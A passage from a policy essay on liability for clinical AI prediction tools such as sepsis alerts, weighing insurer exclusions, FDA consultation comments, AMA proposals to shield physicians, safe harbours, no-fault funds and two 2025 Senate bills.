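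Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty update could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, and an insurer covering many of them would have to pay all the claims together. But if the exclusions spread, hospitals will have to pay from their own funds or patients will bear the loss. Before renewing a policy, a hospital should list its prediction tools, including those built into the record system, and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it covers each one. It should ask specifically about tools the FDA has not cleared.

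Some AI companies are buying malpractice insurance themselves. Anderson cites Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, and says the state is considering shared liability. He sees this as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept part of the risk. One company in a supervised pilot is weak evidence for that, especially since Doctronic's software does far more on its own than a sepsis alert does.

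### Making developers answer

In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals argued in the FDA's consultation on generative AI devices that developers should be responsible for their tools' safety and performance. They said developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The FDA had asked what responsibility health systems and vendors bear after deployment, DHInsights reports. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

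The providers' best argument is that a developer can see patterns that no single hospital can. If a model misses sepsis in patients on beta blockers, each hospital may see one such death a year and suspect nothing, while the developer could find 100 in its combined data and correct the model for everyone. The American Hospital Association (2025), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, made a related request in a letter to the FDA a year earlier, asking for risk-based standards that vendors and developers would have to meet after deployment.

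The main objection is that hospitals cause some of the errors. A developer doesn't choose the local threshold or decide how many nurses are on shift, and it may never learn that staff ignore most alerts. Tanner reports the AMA's principle that responsibility should go to the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. If courts applied that principle consistently, the developer would pay for a badly trained model and the hospital would pay for a late laboratory feed.

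The FDA can require manufacturers to monitor their products and disclose their limits, but courts and legislatures decide who pays damages, so the agency cannot grant everything the providers want. Its advisers disagreed in November 2024 about whether accountability was the agency's business because, as RAPS reports, it does not regulate medical practice. A monitoring rule could still help patients indirectly, since a developer's reports might prove that it knew of a fault. The 2026 consultation concerned generative AI, so it may not change the rules for ordinary sepsis models.

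Industry groups replied that the existing rules are adequate. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, urged the FDA to keep its current approaches and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, according to Bettelheim. It had argued in 2025 that new powers over generative AI "could hinder progress" unless someone first identified a gap, as RAPS reported. A gap is easier to identify for sepsis alerts, because many hospitals use versions the FDA has never reviewed. In an earlier consultation, another manufacturers' group told the FDA that models that do not change on their own may need no monitoring after sale, as MedTech Dive reported. That argument is weak when applied to prediction tools, because an unchanged model can become less accurate as the patient population changes.

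The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) made a better case for restraint. It warned that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks, as some makers of decision support already appear to do. It also asked the FDA to explain when a silent run, which it calls "shadow-mode evaluation", can provide reliable evidence. A clear answer would help hospitals too, because courts would give more weight to a test the FDA accepted.

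Like hospitals and doctors, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association supports manufacturer accountability, but it wants the FDA to compare a tool with the care patients would realistically get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In a rural area, patients might otherwise wait several months for care. In an emergency department, the alternative is usually a nurse using a paper score, so the argument allows a sepsis alert less error.

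### Shielding doctors

In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for errors in tools they require doctors to use, Bettelheim reports. The AMA's best example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check.

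There is a strong case for protecting that doctor, but ordinary negligence law already protects doctors who act reasonably, so a wider shield would mainly help those who do not. It could excuse a doctor who sent home a visibly ill patient because no alert appeared, unless using the tool "as intended" included following the label's warning not to rely on the output alone. It could also leave part of the award unpaid. If the doctor is 20% at fault and immune, and the state uses several liability, the woman's family loses $200,000 unless the law moves that share to someone else. The proposal on required tools avoids this problem, and it is reasonable because a hospital that makes an alert compulsory has taken the choice away from the doctor.

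### Safe harbours for tested tools

A safe harbour would protect hospitals and clinicians from some or all claims if they used a tool that had passed specified tests. The best argument for it is that it would reward testing. At present, a hospital that measures its alert's errors creates evidence that a patient's lawyer can use, and its reward for doing so is uncertain. Hospitals would find it much easier to decide to test if they received protection in return for a silent run, published results and continued monitoring.

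The objection is that if retrospective accuracy were enough to qualify, the law would protect tools that have never changed a patient's outcome, and companies would have even less reason to pay for trials. Maine tried a related scheme in the 1990s that let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed written guidelines, but hardly any defendants used it. A better version might give modest protection for local testing and fuller protection for hospitals that introduce a tool in random order and publish the results. But it should not cover a hospital that ignored its own stopping limits.

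### Compensation without fault

Under a no-fault scheme, a fund pays injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s and funds it with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. A similar fund for prediction tools could pay families whose claims are too small for a lawyer to take. It could also pay each family in proportion to the chance that the error caused the death, which ordinary courts rarely do.

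But the families would still have to prove causation. A vaccine scheme can list injuries that tend to follow a particular dose, but a missed alert leaves the patient with the disease she already had, and nobody can identify which 15 of the 55 deaths were avoidable. New Zealand's no-fault scheme covers failures to diagnose and treat, but it excludes injuries caused wholly or substantially by the patient's underlying condition, so families there would face much the same dispute. Cost is another difficulty, since paying $1 million for one avoidable death a year would add about $18 to every visit in a department with 150 visits a day. A careful hospital would also pay as much as a careless one unless the fund adjusted its levy for each hospital's testing and results.

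### Two federal bills

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems, including software that makes predictions, as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A hospital that substantially modified a system, for example by retraining an alert, could be liable as a developer. The best argument for the bill is that patients would no longer depend on whether their state regards software as a product. The objection is that it would do little about the harder problem of proving causation, since the woman's family would still have to prove that a different score would have saved her.

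Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish and update information about how the model works, how well it performs and where it fails. This would give record-system vendors a new reason to publish the model cards that ONC is about to stop requiring. The bill relies on informed professionals to catch mistakes. That is reasonable for a doctor with time to check a treatment suggestion, but a nurse who knows that an alert misses one case in five still can't tell which patient it has just missed. The protection would also leave doctors and hospitals to bear losses that only the developer could have prevented.

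Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.
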